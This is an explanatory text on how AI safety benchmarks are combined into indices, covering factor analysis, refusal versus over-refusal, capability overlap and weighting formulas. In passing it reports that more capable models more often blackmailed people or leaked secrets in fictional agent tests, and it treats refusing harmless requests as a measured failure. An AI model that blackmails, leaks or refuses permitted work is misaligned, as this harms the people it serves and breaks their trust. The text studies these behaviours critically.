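In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 questions. They placed the AI models on a separate scale for each benchmark, using the same family of statistical models as Zhu's capability scale. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 AI models with complete scores, to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

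One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, but it would explain most of it if safety were a single quantity. The one-factor model also fitted poorly, with a value of 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit where anything below 0.06 counts as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first of the three factors refusal strictness. It links three tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, has almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). The third, contextual harm, has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

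The evidence for the third factor, contextual harm, is weaker than for the first two. Some statistical criteria favour three factors and others favour two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't settle the matter with the number of models they have. The factor may also partly reflect how models word their refusals rather than how safe they are, because the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight whose scoring software just looks for set phrases in the answer.

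The factors also don't correspond neatly to the four properties in our regression. TruthfulQA, one of the two tests behind the truthfulness factor, consists of questions about common misconceptions, so it measures accuracy more than honesty. None of the eight benchmarks includes instructions planted in a document or a week of attempts by skilled attackers to break a model. Adding such tests might well reveal more factors.

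Capability comes closer than safety to having a single scale, since Zhu's estimates and Epoch AI's index rank models in nearly the same order. Two safety indices that use different tests would probably agree less.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, load on the strictness factor in the opposite direction from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other and about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard.

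Requests can be pictured on a line, ordered by how suspicious they look to a model, with the model refusing everything beyond some point. Moving that point towards less suspicious requests makes the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so one score rises and the other falls. Training the model to recognise harmful requests more accurately can raise both scores. The negative correlation suggests that current models differ more in where they start refusing than in how accurately they recognise harmful requests. It doesn't show that developers have to give up one kind of safety to get the other.

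This creates a trap for anyone who chooses an index by how well its parts agree. The average correlation among the three tests is negative:

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.77 - 0.67}{3} = -0.18$$

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard to reward refusing the harmless requests changes the signs of the last two terms and raises the average to +0.78. It also makes the combined score easier to estimate. The ranking of models from a sample of 25 questions had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking before the reversal and 0.96 after it. The reversed composite is much better by statistical standards, but it measures strictness. An example with three imaginary assistants shows why that is a problem.

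| Assistant | Harmful requests refused, first test | Harmful requests refused, second test | Harmless requests answered | Average | Average with last test reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

With the reversed test, an assistant that refuses everything scores higher than one that makes no mistakes. The ordinary average ranks the perfect assistant first, but it still gives the assistant that refuses everything twice the score of the one that answers everything, only because two of the three tests reward refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any total.

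### Why tests of the same property disagree

Two tests of the same property should at least rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings and grouped the rest by what their creators set out to measure.

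Results from tests of the same kind of capability mostly agreed, but results from the safety tests agreed much less. In the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text, many pairs of tests had correlations that were close to zero or negative. The opposition between refusal and over-refusal appeared again, so two large studies have now found it. The overall pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

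The weak agreement among Desai and colleagues' refusal tests is compatible with the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because their group of tests is more varied than that pair. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both use harmful requests and have a language model grade the free-text replies. Desai and colleagues' group includes jailbreaks, prompts in other languages and a multiple-choice test.

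Desai and colleagues found that test format often matters more than subject. They estimated that a shared format adds 0.28 to the correlation between two tests, while a shared subject adds 0.14. When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the test, a shared format added 0.53 and a shared subject added nothing. The multiple-choice refusal test ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark tended to agree more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

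Small details of scoring can cause large errors. One test that Desai and colleagues dropped required one-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 of the models scored zero on those questions. Scores can also change when the model hasn't. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked the same models the same questions again, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of the questions in one benchmark and on 25% in TruthfulQA, whose scoring software measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

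A small sample of models can show a pattern by chance. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found an apparent trade-off. Models that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. When they extended the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

This is roughly what we should expect from chance. If two rankings of $n$ models are unrelated, their rank correlation averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.24 for 18 models and 0.41 for seven, so −0.64 is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

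Even 18 models don't settle the question, partly because several come from the same company and probably had similar training. Leaving out one company at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. We can be more confident that the rankings differ, because when Wang and colleagues split each test's questions into two halves, both halves gave nearly the same ranking. So a shortage of questions can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge.

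Tests can agree when they measure the same behaviour. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate set of jailbreak prompts. With 19 models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation supports using either to measure that behaviour, but it is little evidence about safety in general.

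### Overlap with general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to examine this systematically. It combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between that capability score and the models' scores on many safety tests. In the table, higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour.

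| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing despite a jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Three weapons-knowledge tests | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

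The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like two more capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

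The choice of formula alone can make a safety measure overlap with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, improves with better calibration but also with higher accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20 on the same questions. An index that used the Brier score to measure honesty would therefore count greater knowledge as greater honesty.

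Later studies confirm that some safety tests overlap with capability tests. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a bias test that companies often report when they release a model, ranked models more like a reasoning test. Its questions describe ambiguous situations in which the right answer is that we can't tell. A model may get one wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

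Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests. Models that scored higher were better at customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (0.44). The second correlation fell to 0.16 when they added newer models, though the data are also consistent with no change. Among the more capable models, some avoided blackmail and leaks every time and others almost never did. This fits the conclusion of *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, that capability and safety improve only partly together. The survey cites evidence that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict.

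How much this overlap matters depends on what we mean by safety output. If we want to describe released systems, a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the cause. But we shouldn't credit safety spending with an improvement that came from a larger model if we're measuring what that spending bought. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability, which would at least show where this mistake is likely to be serious.

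Keeping only the tests that have low correlations with capability wouldn't work, because it would keep a test that gave random scores and drop the weapons-knowledge tests, which have strong negative correlations. An index might well need what those tests measure, since a more capable model can give more dangerous help if its safeguards fail.

### Adding up things that don't move together

This evidence counts against a single underlying scale for safety, but it doesn't rule out a safety index. We can combine measurements for two different reasons.

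Factor analysis checks whether a set of tests behaves like five thermometers in one room. The thermometers all respond to the same temperature, so we average them to reduce error, and if one disagrees with the rest, we suspect that it is broken.

The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, gives up to two points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby can have a strong heartbeat and poor muscle tone, and neither reading is wrong. Desai and colleagues mention the score as an exception to their own method. They point out that many safety concepts may also have several parts, in which case weak correlations would reflect the concept rather than poor measurement. Wang and colleagues likewise didn't expect their agent tests to agree, but they object to using one test as a substitute for another.

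Price indices are of this second kind. The fruit index in our first example could add apples and oranges whether or not people who buy more apples also buy more oranges. It needed an accurate count of each fruit and a price to convert one into the other. Similarly, we could add robustness, honesty, refusal accuracy and misuse resistance even if they were unrelated, as long as we measured each one properly and could defend the weights.

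The first condition is hard to meet. The Apgar argument can justify accepting a low correlation between a refusal test and an honesty test, but it helps much less when two tests of the same narrow behaviour give conflicting results. In that case, at least one of them is probably measuring something else, such as how well models handle multiple-choice questions. Each component also needs a scale with meaningful distances between scores, which even Zhu's capability scale may lack.

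Highly correlated benchmarks can also distort a basket. Five of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so a plain average would give refusal five-eighths of the weight only because researchers have written more tests of it. A better basket would include each behaviour once, and it needn't be large. Three tests of 25 questions each reproduced the models' rankings on strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89.

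Choosing the weights is harder. If all the components ranked models in the same order, almost any weights would give the same ranking, but when the components are unrelated, the weights can determine which model comes first. Doctors can check whether the Apgar score weights its components reasonably by comparing newborns' scores with what happens to them afterwards. We could check a safety index's weights this way only for harms common enough to leave records.

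## How weights and formulas decide the result

A composite index combines several indicators into one number, using weights and a formula. The best known is probably the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. An index of AI safety would combine scores like those below, which are for three imaginary systems. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

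| System | Robustness | Honesty | Refusal accuracy | Misuse resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

System A does very well on everything except misuse resistance. B is fairly good all round. C resists misuse better than the others but is mediocre at everything else. Any of the three can come first, depending on the weights and the formula.

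### Getting to one number

The arithmetic has four steps: point every score the same way, put the scores on a common scale, choose weights, and combine.

Making a higher score mean a better result on every measure is usually easy. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) rates 39 organisations on how economically they use AI tokens. Two of its three measures describe how well an organisation reuses text that a model has already processed, so a high value is good. The third is the share of tokens that goes to expensive models, where a high value is bad, so the paper reverses it before adding it in. Safety tests need the same check, because a test of harmless requests can report either the share answered or the share refused.

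Hours, counts and percentages also need a common scale. A popular choice is min-max normalisation, which sets the worst system on each property to 0 and the best to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

Rescaling can change the effective weights without anyone deciding to. Among our three systems, honesty ranges from 0.70 to 0.90, while misuse resistance ranges from 0.40 to 0.95. After rescaling, an extra 0.01 of honesty counts 2.75 times as much as the same gain in misuse resistance (0.55/0.20), even though both properties have a weight of 1/4. The rescaled averages are 0.75 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.25 for C.

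System D scores 0 on robustness, honesty and refusal accuracy and 0.60 on misuse resistance. Nobody would choose it, but adding it to the comparison widens the range of three of the four scales. The averages become 0.784 for B, 0.778 for C and 0.750 for A, so A drops from first to third.

Fixing the end points in advance avoids this problem. An index that runs for several years needs fixed end points anyway, since otherwise a system's score could fall just because a rival improved. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual, lists nine ways to normalise and suggests testing how much the choice affects the outcome. The rest of our example uses the scores without normalising them, which assumes that 0.75 means something similar on each test.

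The two most common ways to combine the scores are the weighted arithmetic mean *M* and the weighted geometric mean *G*:

$$M = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad G = \prod_i x_i^{\,w_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on property $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. These are the results for our systems.

| Method | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.713 | A |
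| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.700 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.55 on misuse resistance and 0.15 on each other property | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.808 | C |

### The exchange rate behind each formula

Economists call the exchange rate between two properties the marginal rate of substitution. We can find it by changing two scores and requiring the changes to cancel out, so that the total stays the same. For the arithmetic mean,

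$$w_i\,\Delta x_i + w_j\,\Delta x_j = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\frac{\Delta x_j}{\Delta x_i} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

With equal weights, one point (0.01) of misuse resistance always offsets one point of honesty. A is 35 points behind B on misuse resistance but 15 points ahead on each of the other three properties, a total of 45, so A wins. With a weight of 0.55 on misuse resistance and 0.15 on each other property, one point of misuse resistance offsets 3.67 points of honesty. A's 45-point lead is then far too small to make up for its lower misuse resistance, so B wins.

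To find where the order changes, let *w* be the weight on misuse resistance and let the other three properties share the rest equally. The totals are then

$$A = 0.90 - 0.50w \qquad B = 0.75 \qquad C \approx 0.633 + 0.317w$$

A leads while *w* is below 0.30, B leads from 0.30 to about 0.37, and C leads above that. This means B leads only if a point of misuse resistance is worth between 1.29 and 1.75 points of any other property. Most people would struggle to say whether their own exchange rate is 1.2 or 1.8, but A leads at 1.2 and C leads at 1.8.

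For the geometric mean, we take logarithms and do the same:

$$\frac{w_i}{x_i}\Delta x_i + \frac{w_j}{x_j}\Delta x_j = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\frac{\Delta x_j}{\Delta x_i} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

The exchange rate now depends on the system's own scores. With equal weights, a small gain in misuse resistance offsets a loss in honesty 2.25 times as large for A (0.90/0.40), but only 0.74 times as large for C (0.70/0.95). The formula gives more credit for improving a system's weakest property, which seems sensible for safety.

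UNDP switched the HDI from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 for a similar reason. It no longer wanted the index to treat health, schooling and income as perfect substitutes. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), World Bank economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new formula. The answer was about $9,000 a year in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe.

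We can see where the 51 cents comes from by applying the same derivation to the HDI, which uses the logarithm of income and measures each component from a floor. With schooling held constant,

$$\text{income that offsets one year of life} = \frac{Y \ln(Y/Y_0)}{L - L_0}$$

where *Y* is income per person, *L* is life expectancy, and $Y_0$ and $L_0$ are the floors. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the floor, so the logarithm was close to zero. A few cents more would have raised its tiny income score by a large percentage, and a geometric mean responds to percentages. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, adds that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the country one place above it.

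A safety index could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one system scores 0.90 on honesty and 0.02 on misuse resistance, and another scores 0.45 and 0.04. If their other scores are the same, their geometric means are identical. The second system's extra 0.02 on misuse resistance makes up for an honesty score half as high, even though it might make no practical difference to an attacker.

UNDP's Francisco Rodríguez replied that the HDI's trade-offs were irrelevant and that calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that UNDP had changed the formula precisely because it disliked the old trade-offs. Ravallion's point seems logically right to me, because perfect substitution is itself a claim about exchange rates.

 

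Index makers need to check the ranking as well as the exchange rate, because a sensible exchange rate doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. Ravallion (2012) proposed an alternative to the HDI with less extreme valuations. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the alternative's trade-offs are more sensible, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

In some AI tests, the choice of formula hardly affects the ranking. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, combines three scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more than a geometric mean does. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70 from the arithmetic mean and 54 from the harmonic mean. (The paper gives 50.6, apparently in error.) Yet switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which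 scores ways of prompting models on moral reasoning and safety, found the same top three methods under four formulas.

We should expect this when systems that do well on one component also do well on the others. But safety scores are often weakly or negatively correlated, so uneven profiles like A's are more likely and the formula matters more.

### Rules that forbid a trade

Some losses may be unacceptable whatever a system gains elsewhere. The simplest index that reflects this is the minimum rule, which rates each system by its lowest score. B then gets 0.75, C gets 0.60 and A gets 0.40, and no improvement in A's honesty can raise its rating.

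The minimum rule suits harms caused by people who can choose their method. A thief who can plant instructions in a document or ask a model directly for help will use whichever works, so blocking one route achieves little while the other stays open. The rule suits ordinary mistakes less well, because false answers and needless refusals add up across millions of conversations, and reducing either helps even if the other stays the same.

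Results under the minimum rule also depend heavily on how hard each test is. If testers switch to an easier misuse test, on which A scores 0.92, B 0.96 and C 0.99, the minimums become 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and A moves from last to first without any change to the systems. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real example of how the rule can affect rankings. It calculated several statistics for each model at many text lengths, then summarised them. Using the mean or median gave rankings similar to the default method, but for one statistic the minimum partly reversed the ranking (correlation −0.31).

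A safety threshold forbids trade-offs between properties below a set level and allows them above it. A threshold of 0.50 on every property rules out A, and B then beats C on the arithmetic mean. Raising the threshold to 0.65 also rules out C.

Thresholds turn small differences in score into large differences in result. If the threshold is 0.50 and a system's true pass rate is 0.52, the system will fail a 100-question test about three times in ten by chance. Testers can reduce this problem by using more questions near the threshold, or by requiring the whole margin of error to lie above it.

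Another approach uses only how the systems rank on each property. The OECD handbook describes such methods as a way to stop a large surplus in one area from offsetting a deficit in another. But they don't protect against a serious weakness. A beats B on three of the four properties, so with equal weights A wins, and it would still win if its misuse resistance fell to zero.

Rankings do make it harder to cheat by training on the test tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. On a set of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the typical number was 13 under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task. An index maker worried about cheating might therefore prefer win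 rates, and add thresholds to catch serious weaknesses.

### Where the weights come from

Most composite indices use equal weights. The OECD handbook warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights and can hide a lack of evidence for that choice. Weighting individual tests equally also gives the most weight to whichever property has the most tests, such as refusal.

Experts can set the weights explicitly. In one common method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and each indicator's average becomes its weight in the index. The handbook recommends this for at most ten or twelve indicators, because experts find longer lists too demanding.

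Averaging experts' weights can produce a winner that no expert would pick. Suppose half the experts give misuse resistance 20 points and half give it 50, and all of them split the rest equally. A ranks first with the 20-point weighting, and C ranks first with the 50-point weighting. B ranks first with the average, 35 points. That may be a reasonable compromise, since B is every expert's second choice, but readers should know that the experts disagreed.

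Factor analysis sets weights from the correlations between scores, so a score that rises and falls with the others gets a large weight. Ravallion argues that this makes sense only if all the components are stand-ins for the same hidden quantity. A safety index weighted by the refusal strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found would give truthfulness almost no weight and would penalise models for answering harmless requests.

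Gross domestic product uses market prices as weights. Ravallion considers such weights defensible when markets are complete and competitive, but buyers of AI have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Misuse resistance would therefore probably have a price weight near zero, which would put A first.

Weights could also be based on current costs. If one more point of misuse resistance costs $4 million and one more point of honesty costs $1 million, the misuse point would count four times as heavily. But a dollar would then buy the same amount of measured "safety" wherever a laboratory spent it, so the index couldn't be used to distinguish useful work from work that is merely expensive.

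Ravallion argues instead that the exchange rate should describe what is worth having, and that a decision-maker should then compare it with relative costs. If the index counts a point of misuse resistance as worth two points of honesty, but a point of misuse resistance costs four times as much as a point of honesty, the laboratory can raise its total more for the same money by working on honesty. The best division of a budget makes the exchange rate equal to the ratio of costs.

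The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each system the weights that flatter it most. For system *o*, a computer solves

$$\max_{w \ge 0} \sum_i w_i x_{io} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_{is} \le 1 \;\text{ for every system } s$$

The method finds the weights that give system *o* the highest total, provided that no system scores above 1 with those weights. It is popular where people can't agree on weights, because no one can complain that the weights were unfair to them.

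In our example all three systems get a perfect 1, A with all its weight on robustness, C with all its weight on misuse resistance, and B with a mixture. A system that scored 0.90 on robustness and 0 on everything else would also get 1. Wong and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where 7 of their 39 organisations had perfect scores, several by putting nearly all the weight on one measure. This is a serious flaw in a safety index, because a dangerous weakness can get a weight of zero.

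Weights also affect what developers work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, modelled a laboratory that spends money to raise its benchmark score but dislikes risk. For a single test, the best weight to publish is

$$v = w \cdot \frac{m}{m + rs}$$

where *w* is the value of an improvement to society, *m* is how readily effort raises the score, *s* is how noisy the result is, and *r* is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. Suppose two tests both have *w*, *m* and *r* equal to 1, but the noise is 0.25 on one and 3 on the other. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.25, although society cares equally about both. So the weights that give developers the best incentives may differ from the weights that best describe how safe a system is.

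### Dynascore and the price of robustness

*Dynaboard* (2021) introduced a public leaderboard meant to estimate exchange rates between measures from data. It tested language models on four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Its total score, the Dynascore, combined performance with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness.

The method borrowed the marginal rate of substitution from economics. It sorted the models by performance, compared each model with the next one down, and averaged the results:

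$$\text{rate for } M = \text{average of } \left|\frac{M_i - M_{i+1}}{\text{performance}_i - \text{performance}_{i+1}}\right|$$

Here *M* is another measure, such as robustness. If the rate for saved memory is 0.5 gigabytes per point of accuracy, a gigabyte saved is worth two points. The platform divided each measure by its rate and took a weighted average, with half the weight on performance and the rest split equally. Users could change the weights. In one example, shifting weight towards speed and memory raised FastText, a small, fast model, from last place to third on the review task.

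In economics, this rate describes how much of one good a person would willingly give up for more of another. Dynascore instead calculated it from differences between the models on the leaderboard, and treated those differences as trades even when one model was better on both measures. On the review task, the published scores imply a rate of about 1.1 points of robustness per point of performance. Nearly half of that comes from comparing ALBERT with BERT, although ALBERT scored better on both measures. *Dynaboard* acknowledges the assumption and presents the rates as starting points for users to adjust.

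Another problem was that the fairness and robustness measures tested only whether a model's answer stayed the same after small changes to the text. A program that always gave the most common answer therefore scored 100 on both. Its Dynascore on the review task was 57.9, slightly above FastText's 57.4, although its performance score was only 36 compared with FastText's 53. Better exchange rates can't fix this, because the measures themselves give high scores to a program that ignores its input.

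### What a total conceals

Every set of weights implies an exchange rate between different kinds of harm. Suppose one more point of honesty prevents 200,000 misleading answers a year, and one more point of misuse resistance saves one life a year. With equal weights, saving one life counts the same as preventing 200,000 misleading answers. If each misleading answer does $1 of damage, the implied value of a life is $200,000. Matching the $10 million value of a statistical life used earlier would require giving misuse resistance 50 times the weight of honesty.

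Ravallion makes a similar complaint about a poverty index that combines child deaths with dirt floors and missing household goods. Its users implicitly accepted a trade-off between a child's life and these other deprivations, and few of them would have known. An index maker can at least state the weights as trade-offs like this one and ask whether anyone would defend them.

The weights also determine whose harm counts. An index built for paying customers would give misuse resistance little weight and favour A, while one built for the general public might favour C. Haupt and colleagues tried out their method using workers' preferences about which tasks AI should take over or help with. They note that this choice leaves out consumers, students and effects on safety, among other things.

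Double counting changes weights less visibly. If an index averages four tests and someone adds a near-copy of one of them, the weight on the property that test measures rises from 1/4 to 2/5. Suppose the copy is a second misuse test with the same results. The totals become 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.76 for C, so C moves from last to first.

Statistics alone can't identify double counting. The OECD handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. The two indicators had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still measure different things. Someone has to decide whether the second of two correlated tests adds a separate reason for concern.

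Averages can also hide the worst case within a single property. Imagine a system that resists 99% of attempts to get help with fraud, hacking and harassment, but only 20% of attempts to get help making a pathogen. Its average across the four categories is 79%, slightly higher than that of a system that resists 78% of attempts in each. Most people would prefer the second system, because the first usually fails on pathogens, where the damage could be greatest.

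Anything an index leaves out has a weight of zero. If misuse resistance is too expensive to test and we average the other three properties, A scores 0.90, B scores 0.75 and C scores 0.63. A therefore has its largest lead when its main weakness has not been tested.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani handles missing evidence by calculating three scores, which count missing items as 0, leave them out, and count them as 1. For A without a misuse test, the scores are 0.675, 0.90 and 0.925. Publishing the range shows readers that evidence is missing, and a cautious buyer can use the lowest score. The method works only for items that someone thought to list.

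### Leaving the weighing to the reader

Many critics would rather publish the separate scores without combining them. The OECD handbook calls people who combine scores "aggregators" and those who don't "non-aggregators", and says the non-aggregators' main objection is that weights are arbitrary.

Aggregators can reply that separate scores only move the weighing to the reader. A hospital without an index still has to choose between A and B. If it values points at constant rates and picks A, it has accepted that a point of misuse resistance is worth less than about 1.29 points of each other property. It may never have thought about this number, and it may choose differently next year for no good reason. Publishing an index at least lets others see the exchange rate and criticise it.

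This argument is good when one organisation must make one choice for many people, as a regulator or a large funder does, but it is weaker when readers are in different situations. A hospital whose trained staff use an assistant under supervision may reasonably care less about misuse than a company that offers one to the public. Ravallion makes the same point about countries, noting that the value of a nearby school depends on whether a household has children.

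The argument is also weaker when the aim is to improve a system. A's developer can see from the separate scores that misuse resistance needs work, and the total adds nothing. But safety per dollar needs a total, because dividing four scores by one budget gives four ratios that may move in different directions.

### Testing the compromises

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a minimum and maximum for each weight. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, start from such limits and check whether a comparison holds for every combination of weights within them.

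In our example, suppose everyone accepts that each property should have a weight between 0.15 and 0.29. With the arithmetic mean, A then comes first under every permitted combination, so there is no need to argue further about the weights. If the upper limit is 0.35, any of the three systems can come first. Publishing the range shows readers whether their disagreement affects the result, but the choice of limits can matter as much as the weights.

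Dominance doesn't depend on weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. B dominates a system E that scores 0.70 on everything, so E can't beat B under any of the means above, whatever the weights. None of A, B and C dominates another.

But dominance settles few comparisons when there are many properties. If the properties are unrelated, the chance that one of two systems is better on all of them is 1 in 8 with four properties and 1 in 512 with ten. Dominance is more useful with a short list. Haupt and colleagues rated 317 test questions on two measures of their relevance to what workers want from AI, and all but 8 were dominated by at least one other question.

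Index makers can also show how rankings change across many sets of weights. If every combination of weights is equally likely, A comes first in about 65% of cases, C in 26% and B in 9%. But B comes last in fewer than 1% of cases, so it appeals to anyone who wants to avoid a bad choice. These percentages include extreme weights that hardly anyone would defend, such as 0.98 on honesty, so they aren't probabilities that a system is the safest.

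Two versions of an index can be highly correlated and still give very different results for some countries. Ravallion compared the HDI with his alternative and found a correlation of 0.98, yet New Zealand fell from 3rd to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd. He also examined an index that the World Bank used to allocate aid. A version that gave extra weight to governance had a correlation of 0.96 with the equally weighted version, but it changed the aid of 31 out of 77 countries by at least 20%, because the Bank's formula turned small differences in score into large differences in aid. A funder that tied grants to a safety index could have the same problem.

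Measurement error widens the range further. Ravallion describes work by Bjørn Høyland, Karl Moene and Fredrik Willumsen on the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business. Georgia was 18th, but its 95% interval ran from 11th to 59th. The three researchers recommend publishing a few broad groups instead of exact ranks. For our systems, that would mean listing A, B and C together, with their separate scores, and placing E below B.

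## Company grades and model scores already in use

Several organisations already combine evidence about AI safety into a single score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*, now in its fourth edition (July 2026). Other scores rate how models behave on tests.

### From 37 indicators to one grade

The July edition covers nine companies and sorts its 37 indicators into six domains.

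| Domain | Indicators | An example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Testing for dangerous capabilities before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger safeguards |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling very advanced AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers |
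| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the instructions given to a chatbot |

The institute's staff collect public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they know best. There are no fixed weights, so each expert decides how much each indicator counts.

A grade of A is worth 4 points, B is worth 3, C is worth 2, D is worth 1 and F is worth 0. A plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. The institute averages the experts' points in each domain, then averages the six domains:

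$$T = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6} g_d$$

Here $g_d$ is a company's average grade in domain $d$ and $T$ is its total. The institute converts the total back into a letter by rounding down, so 2.31 is a C+ and 2.28 is a C.

One extra point in any domain raises the total by a sixth of a point, so a rise from F to D in existential safety counts as much as a rise from C to B in information sharing. In risk assessment, moving from D to C means going from "fragmented" assessments with no outside review to "partial" ones with a little outside input. A point is therefore one step on a verbal scale and has no fixed relation to accidents or deaths. The steps are also uneven at the bottom, where an expert adds 0.7 points by raising an F to a D- but only 0.3 by raising a D- to a D.

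The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or which indicators they cared about.

### Company practice and model behaviour

Only four of the 37 indicators are models' scores on safety tests, and all four are in the current harms domain. An expert who weighted that domain's nine indicators equally would give the four tests about 7% of a company's total. Most of the other indicators describe what companies do, such as whether they test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders check the results and support safety laws. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (August 2026) similarly warns that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

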